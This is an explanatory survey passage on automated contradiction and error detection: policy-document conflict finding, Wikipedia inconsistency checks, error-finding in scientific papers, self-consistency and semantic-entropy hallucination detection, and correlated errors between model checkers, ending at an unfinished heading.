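### Labelling a pair and finding the pair

The standard tool for comparing two statements is a classifier trained for natural language inference (NLI). It takes both statements as input and assigns a probability to each of the three labels. Given the newsletter's claim that the clinic has never closed and its mention of a two-week closure, the classifier might assign 0.96 to contradiction, 0.01 to support and 0.03 to neither.

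But someone has to supply the pairs to compare, and a collection of n clauses contains n(n − 1)/2 of them. The 1,755 clauses in one of Sami and colleagues' test sets form 1,539,135 pairs, of which only 100 were known contradictions. A 1% false-positive rate would produce about eight false alarms in a document of 40 sentences, but more than 15,000 in this test set.

Single clauses are also hard to interpret. "The supervisor shall approve all requests" might be about leave, overtime or purchasing, and an NLI classifier given only this sentence can't determine which.

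One alternative is to give a language model a whole document and ask it to list the contradictions. When Sami and colleagues tried this with two models, the models found over 90% of the contradictions within documents, but fewer than 14% of their flags were correct. The models could not find conflicts between documents because they saw only one document at a time.

### How CLASH narrows the search

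Sami and colleagues' own system, CLASH, discards most pairs using methods that need little computation, then examines the few that remain closely. The numbers below are for 100 personnel policy documents from a local government.

1. **Add context.** A language model writes a sentence explaining what each clause does and whom it applies to. For the clause about supervisors, it might add that the rule concerns vacation requests.
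2. **Retrieve likely conflicts.** The system turns each clause, with its added sentence, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the 50 clauses with the most similar lists. A language model also invents a statement that would contradict the clause. The system ranks the 50 by their similarity to both the real clause and the invented one, and keeps the top 25. After removing duplicates, it has about 31,000 pairs.
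3. **Screen broadly.** A small, fast model, GPT-5 mini, goes through these pairs in batches and keeps anything that might be a contradiction. This leaves 490 pairs, including 92 of the 100 known contradictions.
4. **Re-read in the source.** A stronger model judges each remaining pair separately, with the five clauses before and after each statement in its original document.

The invented statement in the second step helps because a contradicting clause may be worded quite differently from the rule it contradicts. If a rule bars employees from scheduling leave in their final two weeks, the system also looks for text similar to a rule that allows it.

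The last step removes most of the false alarms. Given only the two clauses, GPT-5.1 confirmed 81 of the known contradictions and wrongly flagged 29 other pairs. Given the surrounding text as well, it confirmed 76 and wrongly flagged five. Policies often state a general rule in one sentence and an exception in the next, so a rule that seems to contradict another document may have an exception that resolves the contradiction. The extra text also led the model to dismiss five real contradictions.

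Phi-4, a smaller model, depended on the context even more and rejected none of the false candidates without it. Adding the context cut its false positives from 214 to 9, but Phi-4 also rejected 27 of the 92 real contradictions. Letting a model search for more evidence with tools didn't help. The best single agent with search tools performed well below a model that only read the ten neighbouring clauses on each side of the comparison.

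#### What the scores cover

Sami and colleagues report their results as F1, a single number that is high only if precision and the detection rate are both high:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

In the local government's policies, 76 of the 81 contradictions GPT-5.1 flagged were real, a precision of 93.8%. Its detection rate was 76%, for an F1 of 0.840. CLASH scored 0.869 on a university's personnel rules and up to 0.921 on a set of non-disclosure agreements.

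The paper contrasts these scores with at most 0.340 for NLI and whole-document prompting in "matched comparisons". That maximum excludes the NLI classifier's scores of 0.611 and 0.469 on the two sets of personnel rules, where it classified pairs that CLASH had already picked out. So an NLI classifier is mediocre rather than useless once another system has found the pairs. It nearly always missed conflicts over deadlines and who has the authority to decide.

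CLASH is weakest at finding contradictions between documents, the task people would find hardest. In the local government's policies, the models found only 55% to 59% of these, compared with 82% to 94% of contradictions within a document.

Sami and colleagues also wrote the conflicts in two of the three test sets. They took a real clause, wrote a second one that contradicted it and inserted the second into the same document or another one. In the third set, made up of non-disclosure agreements, people had labelled the contradictions, but the system had to compare clauses with only 12 fixed statements, such as that the recipient may keep some confidential information after returning the rest. This much narrower search produced the highest score.

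#### Five real conflicts

The system did find some contradictions that nobody had planted. Three were in the rules of the University of South Florida:

- Two policies require different forms for the same discrimination report.
- One rule says that employees without permanent status can be dismissed with no right to a grievance, while another lets them file one if the university misapplies a regulation.
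- Employees must be in pay status to receive any raise, but those returning from unpaid leave are guaranteed the raises they missed.

The other two were in the US Defense Department's rules for civilian staff. One concerns the performance rating needed for a bonus, and the other concerns whether military spouses or people on a re-employment list come first in hiring.

The conflict over forms might not count as a contradiction under the paper's test, since an employee could satisfy both policies by filing both forms. But someone who had read only one policy wouldn't know to file both, so the conflict is still worth fixing.

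For the Defense Department's rules, a vote among four models and a check by hand reduced 30 candidates to the two confirmed conflicts. That is a much smaller share than one would expect from the 93.8% precision on planted contradictions. Nobody knows how many real conflicts the system missed.

### Contradictions across Wikipedia

Wikipedia has far too many pairs of passages to compare them all, so *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) presents a system, CLAIRE, that checks one fact at a time. CLAIRE searches the encyclopedia for passages that might contradict the fact, reads them, and uses what it finds to choose the next search. It can also look up the difference between people with similar names or ask a language model to explain a technical term. It then gives the fact an inconsistency score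 from 0 to 1.

For example, Wikipedia's article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer said Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936. Costa's article said he was born in February 1902, so he was 34 for most of that year. Neither article looks wrong by itself.

Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 facts drawn at random from the English Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of these conflicted with something else in the encyclopedia. That is 3.3% of the sample, with a 99% confidence interval from 1.6% to 5.0%.

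The researchers describe 3.3% as a minimum because CLAIRE may have missed contradictions among the other 656 facts. The true share could be lower, though, if the sample contained unusually many contradictions. Even 1.6% would be tens of millions of facts.

Some contradictions in Wikipedia affect tests of other software, because researchers often use Wikipedia to decide which answers are correct. In FEVEROUS, a collection of claims for testing fact-checking programs, 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported conflicted with another part of Wikipedia. A program that found the conflicting passage would be marked wrong for a reasonable answer.

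#### Help for editors

Nearly half of CLAIRE's 44 flags were wrong, so it is better suited to suggesting passages for a person to check than to making corrections. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors tested it this way, each spending 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with CLAIRE and 30 minutes on another with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies with CLAIRE.

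The study had only eight participants. The researchers also chose articles they knew contained several inconsistencies, so the study doesn't show how much time editors would waste on false flags in articles without any.

#### WikiCollide

To test automatic systems, Semnani and colleagues built WikiCollide, a set of 955 Wikipedia facts, about a third of which conflict with another passage. On the test half, CLAIRE had an AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.722 for a simpler program that searched once and then applied NLI to each passage. CLAIRE's more elaborate search therefore added little.

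These results are from GPT-4o, and newer models would probably do better. The test is also deliberately hard. The researchers first removed facts for which a basic search found no sign of a conflict, so many of the consistent facts that remain look suspicious.

Many of the false flags came from treating two people as one. An article on the gunmaker John Browning gives 1859 as the birth year of a Jonathan Browning, and another article gives 1805, but the man born in 1805 was the father of the man born in 1859. Other false flags came from rounding, translated titles, and facts about different periods. CLAIRE could also flag a difference between two people's beliefs as a contradiction in the encyclopedia.

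The "consistent" labels are also less certain than the "inconsistent" ones, because one passage is enough to show a contradiction but nobody can read all of Wikipedia to rule one out. The annotators looked at an average of 21 passages for each fact they labelled consistent, and CLAIRE had helped to find those passages. If CLAIRE missed a contradiction, the annotators could have missed it too, and CLAIRE's wrong answer would then count as correct.

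### Contradictions within one document

A single document is short enough for a model to read whole, but early models were still bad at finding contradictions in one. *CONTRADOC* (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2023) collected 449 news articles, stories and Wikipedia texts that each contained one planted contradiction, and 442 without one. When asked whether a text contradicted itself, yes or no, GPT-4 was right 53.8% of the time, barely better than chance. It almost always answered "no" and caught only 8% of the contradictions.

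GPT-4's results depended heavily on the wording of the question. When it had to quote the sentences involved, it answered "yes" for 39% of the contradictory documents. When told that a document definitely contained a contradiction, it included the planted sentence among its five best guesses 70% of the time. So the model could often recognise a contradiction that it didn't report unless told one was there.

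People also did poorly at this. On 75 of the contradictory documents, human readers identified the planted sentence 27% of the time and GPT-4 35% of the time. The readers may have lost track of details in the longer texts. Only one person read each document, so a careful editor might do considerably better.

By 2026, the main problem had become false positives. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, by then an older model, on the same documents. The model caught 76.3% of the contradictory documents but also flagged 39.9% of the others. Asking it to review its answer, and to change it unless it was very confident, lowered the detection rate to 67% and the false-positive rate to 14.4%.

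If one document in 20 contained a contradiction, about 9% of flags would be correct with the plain question and 20% with the review. Even with the review, an editor would have to dismiss four false flags for every correct one.

A model can also correctly report that a document contradicts itself but miss some of the contradictions. Tan and colleagues joined contradictory documents in pairs, so that each new document had two planted sentences. GPT-4o labelled 87.7% of these documents contradictory but never quoted both planted sentences. It quoted about two sentences on average, so it probably stopped after finding one contradiction and quoting the two sentences that conflicted.

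So the researchers deleted the sentences the model had quoted and asked again until it answered "no". GPT-4o then found both planted sentences in 35% of documents, but it quoted nearly eight sentences per document, most of them irrelevant. Having the model filter its list cut this to two or three sentences, but the share of documents with both planted sentences on the list fell to 5%.

Some contradictions also depend on knowledge that isn't in the text. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025), which tests models on plot holes in stories, notes that readers often need knowledge of the world to spot them. In one of Li and colleagues' documents, a narrator slams a door, and then the door opens. To see the conflict, a reader has to know that slamming a door shuts it.

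### Searching scientific papers for errors

Researchers have also asked models to look for errors in scientific papers. Some errors are contradictions, such as a number in the text that doesn't match a table, and others are mistakes in a proof or formula.

AI models were still performing poorly at finding errors in scientific papers as recently as May 2025. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. OpenAI's o3, the best of the ten, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its flags were correct.

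That December, *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) reported much better results with GPT-5. One copy of the model listed a paper's objective mistakes, and another copy checked the list and removed false alarms. The researchers ran this checker on 2,500 published papers on AI and reviewed 316 of the reported mistakes themselves, of which 263 were real. The checker also found 60% of the 90 mistakes they planted in their own papers.

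Google's Paper Assistant Tool divides a paper into sections, uses more computing on the harder ones, then combines its reports on the sections and checks them with web searches. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested it on 29 of the errors collected by Son and colleagues, all in mathematical proofs or equations. The tool found 26, while a single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16.

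Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several general-purpose models and two commercial review tools. GPT-5.5 found the most, 71, and one of the commercial tools found the fewest, 30.

| Study and checker | Errors sought | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues, o3 | 91 real errors in many sciences | 21.1% | 6.1% |
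| Bianchi and colleagues, GPT-5 | 90 planted errors (precision from published papers) | 60% | 83.2% |
| Jayaram and colleagues, one Gemini request | 29 real errors in proofs and equations | 55.2% | Not reported |
| Jayaram and colleagues, Google's tool | The same 29 errors | 89.7% | Not reported |
| Litvak, GPT-5.5 | 100 planted errors in psychology | 71% | Not measured |

Models have clearly improved, but by less than the table suggests. Jayaram and colleagues gave credit for any description equivalent to the real error, while Son and colleagues graded more strictly. o3 was also strongest on proofs. Given four tries, it found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images.

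The 6.1% precision is probably too low as well. Son and colleagues counted a flag as false unless it matched an error on their list, and most of their papers had only one listed error. The models may have found real errors outside the list, though Son and colleagues thought this very unlikely. Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and most of the flags they checked were correct. If Son and colleagues' papers contained close to that many small mistakes, even an excellent checker would have seemed imprecise.

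Bianchi and colleagues' 83.2% needs some caution too. They measured it only on papers in which the checker had flagged something potentially serious, and they themselves judged about a third of the confirmed mistakes to be serious.

The missing precision figures matter because a tool can find more errors by flagging more passages. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers and found 71 planted errors. Some of the other comments may have identified real flaws in the original papers, but nobody checked them.

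In a survey of authors who tried Google's tool before submitting to two computer science conferences, over 90% of respondents called the feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 56% at one conference and 65% at the other said it was mostly or entirely factual. An author who knows the paper well can quickly dismiss a wrong comment, but a journal editor might not be able to.

Together, the systems in Litvak's test found 93 of the 100 errors. The seven they all missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted a paper's statement that it reported all its measures and exclusions. A missing sentence can't contradict anything, so detecting the omission requires knowing that the sentence should be there.

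### Planted and natural contradictions

Testers plant contradictions in documents so that they know which ones the checker should find. They can also count false positives by running the checker on a clean copy. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) does both, using four long documents with 16 planted conflicts between distant sections. According to a review that Sami and colleagues cite, 87% of the conflict cases in 46 studies of regulations were synthetic.

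Whoever plants the contradictions in a test also decides how hard they are to find. In *ContraVis* (2026), a language model writes contradictions for legal contracts, an NLI classifier scores them, and its scores determine which ones count as valid. Experts then review those that pass. Contradictions too subtle for the classifier are left out, so the test can't show whether other checkers would miss them.

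A tester can make the test harder instead. The models found nearly all of Litvak's first set of errors, so Litvak wrote subtler ones, partly by deleting text. The 71% therefore depends on Litvak's choice of errors as much as on GPT-5.5's ability. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and Payan, 2025) used language models to write errors that undermine a paper's main claims, which leaves open whether models more easily spot the kinds of errors that models write.

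Planted contradictions can also differ in kind from natural ones. In WikiCollide, 55% of the contradictions involved numbers, and many were off by only one, often in a date. Only 14% of the contradictions planted in Li and colleagues' documents involved numbers. Others changed someone's mood or opinion, as when a rescue team searches "happily" for a missing boy. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their contradictions don't always resemble human mistakes. Natural contradictions aren't necessarily harder to detect, though, since GPT-4 did best on the planted ones that involved numbers.

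The widest gap between results on planted and natural errors appears in *sciwrite-lint* (2026), which describes a program that checks citations and cross-references in scientific papers. The program caught 67 of 68 planted errors with no false alarms. But when Claude Sonnet reviewed its top findings on real papers, it rated only 14% correct, 60% false and the rest uncertain. Most of the false alarms came from looking up references in databases, while the planted errors tested only the easiest part of the job, such as spotting a citation with no matching entry.

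Natural errors make a more realistic test, but the test can include only errors that someone has already noticed. Son and colleagues used errors that readers had reported or authors had found, and Semnani and colleagues used contradictions that their own software had helped to find. Neither set can be used to estimate how many errors both people and software miss. The most informative test may be the one Bianchi and colleagues used. They planted errors to estimate the detection rate and checked flags on unaltered documents to estimate precision.

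### Why a consistent document can still be false

Deleting the newsletter's sentence about home visits would leave a contradiction checker with nothing to flag, but the newsletter would still claim that the clinic had never closed.

A paper in Bianchi and colleagues' study contained a false claim of this kind. It said a dataset had 30 million pairs of examples and that the researchers had trained their model on the first 15 million. Those numbers are consistent with each other, but the dataset really had about 0.3 million pairs. GPT-5 flagged the error without a search tool, so it must have learned the dataset's size in training. This is fact-checking, which works only if the model has learned the fact and reproduces it correctly.

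Documents that agree with each other can also be wrong, as can a chatbot's repeated answers, because each can repeat the same mistake. Resolving a contradiction can even introduce an error. For example, an editor could settle the conflict over Lúcio Costa's age by changing his birth year to 1907, which would make the two articles agree but leave both wrong.

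## Checking a model by comparing its repeated answers

A contradiction checker can't test the clinic's opening year if the newsletter mentions it only once. But if a chatbot supplied the year, the clinic can ask it several more times and see whether the answer changes. Details that a model makes up tend to vary between answers, while well-known facts tend to recur.

A model's repeated answers can agree or differ because it draws each token from a list of probabilities. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Lionel Messi is a". Most of the probability goes to "footballer", so nearly every draw produces that word. After "John Smith is a", many occupations are about equally likely, so repeated draws produce different ones.

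### SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT gives each sentence of an answer a score from 0 to 1. The user resends the request to the same model, typically 20 times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. A program then compares each sentence of the first answer with each new answer.

Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of comparing a sentence with the new answers. In the most accurate, they prompted a language model to classify whether each new answer supports the sentence. The sentence's score is the average of the results, with "yes" counted as 0 and "no" as 1. If 15 of 20 new answers don't support the claim that the clinic opened in 2019, the sentence scores 0.75. Another method uses a natural language inference classifier to estimate the probability that a new answer contradicts the sentence.

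The test used 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people. Annotators found inaccuracies in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers scored each method by the area under a curve that plots precision against the detection rate. Flagging sentences at random scores 73, because 73% of the flags would be correct. The yes-or-no version scored 93.4, the classifier version 92.5, and the best method based on GPT-3's own word probabilities 87.5. A harder task was to find wholly invented sentences in passages that were not entirely invented. The yes-or-no version scored 53.2 on this task, compared with 29.7 for random flagging.

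The program did better when it could check GPT-3's passages against an outside source. When it used the opening paragraphs of the real Wikipedia articles instead of GPT-3's repeated answers, the correlation between its scores and people's ratings of whole passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86.

The yes-or-no version also takes a lot of computation. For a passage of eight sentences, it needs 20 extra answers and then 160 comparisons, though four extra answers did almost as well, with a correlation of 0.76. The extra answers must come from the model that wrote the text, so a reader who has only the finished newsletter can't use this method.

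### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use the same idea in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to score a question instead of a sentence. They try to detect what they call confabulations, which are answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they depend on something irrelevant such as the random seed. For example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets might sometimes name the right variant of KRAS and sometimes the wrong one.

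The method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
2. Put answers that mean the same thing into one group. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model or an inference classifier decides.
3. Find each group's share of the answers, p, and calculate the entropy, −Σ p ln p.

Suppose the clinic asks a chatbot when it opened. Seven answers say 2019, two say 2017 and one says 2021.

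| Group | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.7 | 0.250 |
| 2017 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| 2021 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 1 | 0.802 |

The semantic entropy is about 0.80 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

The grouping matters because a model can phrase one fact in many ways. If the seven answers that give 2019 were all worded differently and the program counted each one separately, the score would be 2.16, close to the maximum, even though most of the answers have the same meaning.

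Suppose that all ten answers are 2019 but the clinic opened in 2018. There is only one group, so p is 1, ln 1 is 0, and the entropy is zero. Ten correct answers would also score zero. The score measures how much the answers vary, so it can detect uncertainty but not a mistake that the model makes every time. As Farquhar said in a statement from the University of Oxford (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

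(The version in the example, which just counts answers, is a simplification for models that don't reveal their probabilities. The full version weights each answer by its probability. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two did about equally well.)

#### The 2024 results

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. They withheld the passages that contained the answers because the models made too few mistakes with them. The method's average AUROC for picking out wrong answers was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without the grouping step and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true. These figures count every wrong answer, including consistent mistakes the method isn't meant to find, so it is presumably better at detecting confabulations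 alone.

A long text needs an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may cover different things. The researchers had a model split 21 biographies by GPT-4 into 150 separate claims and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the program compared the new answers with the original claim. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

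The grouping can also go wrong. One model dated the launch of a British television service to 1998 in some answers and to October 1, 1998 in others. The program put these answers in separate groups because the year doesn't imply the day, and so it flagged a correct answer.

### Mistakes that recur every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well semantic entropy detects consistent mistakes. (This is a different Tan from the one who tested GPT-4o on contradictory documents.) They called an error self-consistent if 15 extra answers all had the same meaning as the first. Across four open models, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on other errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Below 0.5, the method tended to rate right answers as more suspicious than the wrong ones, because right answers vary a little and self-consistent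 errors, by definition, hardly vary at all.

The low scores therefore follow almost directly from how the researchers chose the errors. Their more worrying finding is that as models in the Qwen and Llama families got larger, inconsistent errors became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. As a result, repeated sampling could not detect a growing share of the remaining mistakes.

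Those models are old and mostly small, but tests on newer ones suggest the same. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed answers that 53 people on a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 answers per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard four-option science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. In 48% of those cases, the answer was wrong.

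Ding also ran a smaller check on three Claude models, with 48 of the same questions and ten answers to each. When at least 80% of the answers agreed, they were wrong 20% of the time for Sonnet 4.6, 36% for Opus 4.7 and 43% for Haiku 4.5. Opus was the most consistent of the three but got slightly fewer questions right than Sonnet. (The difference was about two questions, so it says little about which model is better.)

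These error rates would be far lower on ordinary questions, and a few of the GPQA questions may have the wrong answer marked as correct. Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content in every order for only 56% of questions. Repeating a question word for word also repeats anything in it that misleads the model. Shuffling the options between samples should expose some of these mistakes without requiring more samples.

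#### What reasoning does to the errors

Most leading models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of this reasoning by running two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, eight times per problem. He calculated how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. For example, if a model gives five wrong answers and only three of them are identical, with the other two different from each other, 3 of the 10 possible pairs match, so the figure is 0.3.

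Reasoning raised this figure in all ten comparisons. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model, so the errors that remained looked more like settled answers. But reasoning also cut the share of problems on which the model got fewer than half of its eight answers right, from 37% to 14% on average across the comparisons.

Althoubi's title suggests a worse performance than he found. Across all eight models he tested, entropy over the sampled answers had an average AUROC between 0.83 and 0.88, at least as good as in the 2024 study. Repeated sampling is still useful for ranking answers by their risk of error, but it is a poor way to confirm that a particular answer is correct, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

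How often a model's repeated answers all agree on a mistake depends on the model and the questions. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), a DeepSeek model made nine errors, and in four of them all three extra answers supported the mistake. The same happened in two of Claude Sonnet's eight errors. *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that refine a whole passage in stages instead of writing it token by token. It classes 13.4% of their errors as stable, and nearly all of those were identical in all 20 runs.

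*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that agents, models that carry out a task in several steps, were right more often across all tasks when they were consistent. On hard tasks, 52 of 61 consistent results were wrong, but the study defined a hard task as one that the models got right less than 40% of the time, so most results would have been wrong anyway. About 30% of the apparent mistakes also came from something other than a consistently wrong agent.

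Long answers are also harder to check because a later claim may build on an earlier invention. If a chatbot has already invented 2009 as the year a clinic opened, it will probably say every time that 2019 was the tenth anniversary. In tests of four small Qwen3 models, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that semantic entropy, a measure of how much repeated answers differ in meaning, was 28% to 34% lower for the later invented claims in a run than for the first. The later claims were nearly four times as numerous. A checker could therefore flag the first invention and pass the rest.

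*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that comparing one model's answers with another's catches some errors that asking the same model repeatedly misses. This works only when the two models don't make the same mistake.

### Cheaper versions

Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, so researchers have looked for shortcuts. The simplest is to stop asking once the answers clearly agree. In Ding's data, this cut the average number of samples from 50 to about 20 without raising the error rate of the majority answer. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to estimate semantic entropy with less computation.

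*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a simple program, called a probe, to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal activity, so a single answer is enough. But this requires access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have. Even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would miss consistent mistakes, as semantic entropy itself does.

Asking the model how sure it is takes even less computation, but whether this works seems to depend on the model. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on the user's own device. The model's stated confidence averaged about 99%, which made it useless as a warning, and comparing five answers was the only signal that worked on both trivia and arithmetic. But in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, agreement among three extra answers was the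 weakest signal for both DeepSeek (AUROC 0.77) and Sonnet (0.79).

Reported accuracy varies just as much. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.60 for semantic entropy and 0.58 for SelfCheckGPT-style scores, compared with 0.82 for its own detector, which combines 31 signals. A comparison in a paper that introduces a rival method may be biased against the older ones, but the gap between 0.60 and Althoubi's 0.83 or more is a good reason to test the method on one's own questions before relying on it.

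### Rephrased and linked questions

Another approach is to ask different questions whose answers must be consistent with each other. If a chatbot answers that A was born before B, B before C, and C before A, a checker can tell without looking up the dates that at least one answer is wrong.

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, ran this test on sets of 20 historical figures. They asked about every pair in both orders, which made 380 questions per set. They then estimated how many answers would have to change for all 20 people to fit into one order, as a percentage of 190, the most that could ever be needed. GPT-4o scored 1.1% for recent figures such as Steve Jobs but 13.7% for medieval ones such as the poet Hugh Primas. One would expect this difference if a model's guesses vary more than its answers about well-known facts.

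The researchers also gave models invented maps whose directions couldn't all be true. In a simple version, A is east of B, B east of C, and C east of A. The models had to say where one place lay relative to another or report that the directions were inconsistent. Over 380 attempts, GPT-4o recognised the contradiction 15% of the time and o4-mini, a model trained to reason, 99% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, did so only 58% of the time. All the maps were contradictory, so the test can't measure a false-positive rate.

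Recognising a contradiction in the premises is also a different skill from avoiding contradictions between separate answers. o4-mini scored 14.7% on the medieval figures, no better than GPT-4o. o4-mini was given each question separately, so it had no earlier answers to compare.

Newer models still make mistakes when the form of a question changes. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 350 families of questions, each with a basic version and logical rewordings of it. For example, "if the clinic is open, a nurse is there" might become "if no nurse is there, the clinic is not open".

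| Model | Basic questions right | Families answered consistently |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

GPT-5.4 and its mini version look identical on the basic questions, so the rewordings uncover a weakness that ordinary accuracy hides.

Some inconsistency comes from how the questions are worded, though. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each scored at least 60 points lower when a question began "does it not follow" than with other negative wordings. In everyday English, someone who thinks the conclusion does follow would naturally answer "yes" to "does it not follow that the clinic is closed?", so a model that reads the question this way is marked wrong for a reasonable interpretation.

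Probabilities allow a similar check. If a model gives a statement a 70% chance of being true and, when asked separately, a 45% chance of being false, the two add up to 115% instead of 100%. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) found that such gaps were larger than the changes caused by paraphrasing in all three models it covers. When the models could see relevant evidence, though, about three-quarters of the pairs from the Qwen and Llama models added up to exactly 100%.

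*Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026) tests models on repeated and reworded questions that people find easy. To pass, a model must answer every repeat and close variant of a question correctly. Models from several developers fail a question as simple as how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them.

Linked questions can catch a mistake that depends on the wording or conflicts with another of the model's answers, but not one that fits all its other answers. Lin and colleagues imagine a model whose answers are perfectly coherent even though they place every country at the North Pole and give each an area of one square metre. Their attempt to teach small models the correct facts also showed that accuracy can rise while consistency falls. After training on dates, Qwen2-7B got 65% of those for the recent figures right, up from 40%, but its inconsistency score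 for the same people rose by 12 points, to 44%.

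## Why one model often misses another model's errors

If a model makes the same mistake every time it answers, asking it again won't reveal the mistake, but asking a different model might. How much the second model helps depends on whether both models get the same items wrong.

Suppose a collection of documents contains 1,000 contradictions, and two checkers each miss 10% of them. If their misses are unrelated, the second checker catches 90 of the 100 contradictions that the first one missed, and only 10 get past both. To allow for related misses, write p for the share that each checker misses and φ (phi) for the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Then:

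share missed by both = p² + φp(1 − p)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of language-model judges. At that correlation, two checkers that each miss 10% of contradictions would both miss 0.01 + 0.39 × 0.09, or about 4.5%, which is 45 in 1,000. The second checker is still worth having, but it would catch 55 of the first one's 100 misses, instead of the 90 it would catch if their errors were independent.

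The same formula applies to false alarms. If a school acts only when two authorship detectors both flag an essay, and each has a false-positive rate of 1%, the benefit of adding the second detector again depends on how correlated their false positives are.

| Correlation φ | Contradictions missed by both, out of 1,000 | Human essays flagged by both, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.39 | 45 | 40 |
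| 1 | 100 | 100 |

The correlation between two particular tools may be very different from 0.39. Kohli's judges were wrong about a third of the time, much more often than a good detector is.

### How often two models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors. It uses 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

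| Leaderboard | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 60% | 33% |

A few pairs of models made almost identical errors. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

The random baseline incorrectly assumes that all wrong options are equally attractive. Some models also tend to choose certain letters. Ali (2026) found in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* that letter preference was the largest shared pattern across 24 models once overall skill was set aside, though it came mainly from one very small model. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) accounts for such habits by shuffling the models' answers between questions. It tested three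 models that answer questions about images. When two of them were both wrong, they chose the same option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% after shuffling.

Kim and colleagues then looked for what made some pairs of models more alike. On the Hugging Face questions, two models from the same company shared a wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs, and two with the same base architecture did so about 8 points more often. Accuracy also mattered, especially on Helm. There, if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they shared wrong answers about 13 points more often, while having the same developer added only 2 points. Someone who picks the best model from each of two companies may therefore end up with a pair whose remaining mistakes overlap a lot.

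#### What this does to a judge's marks

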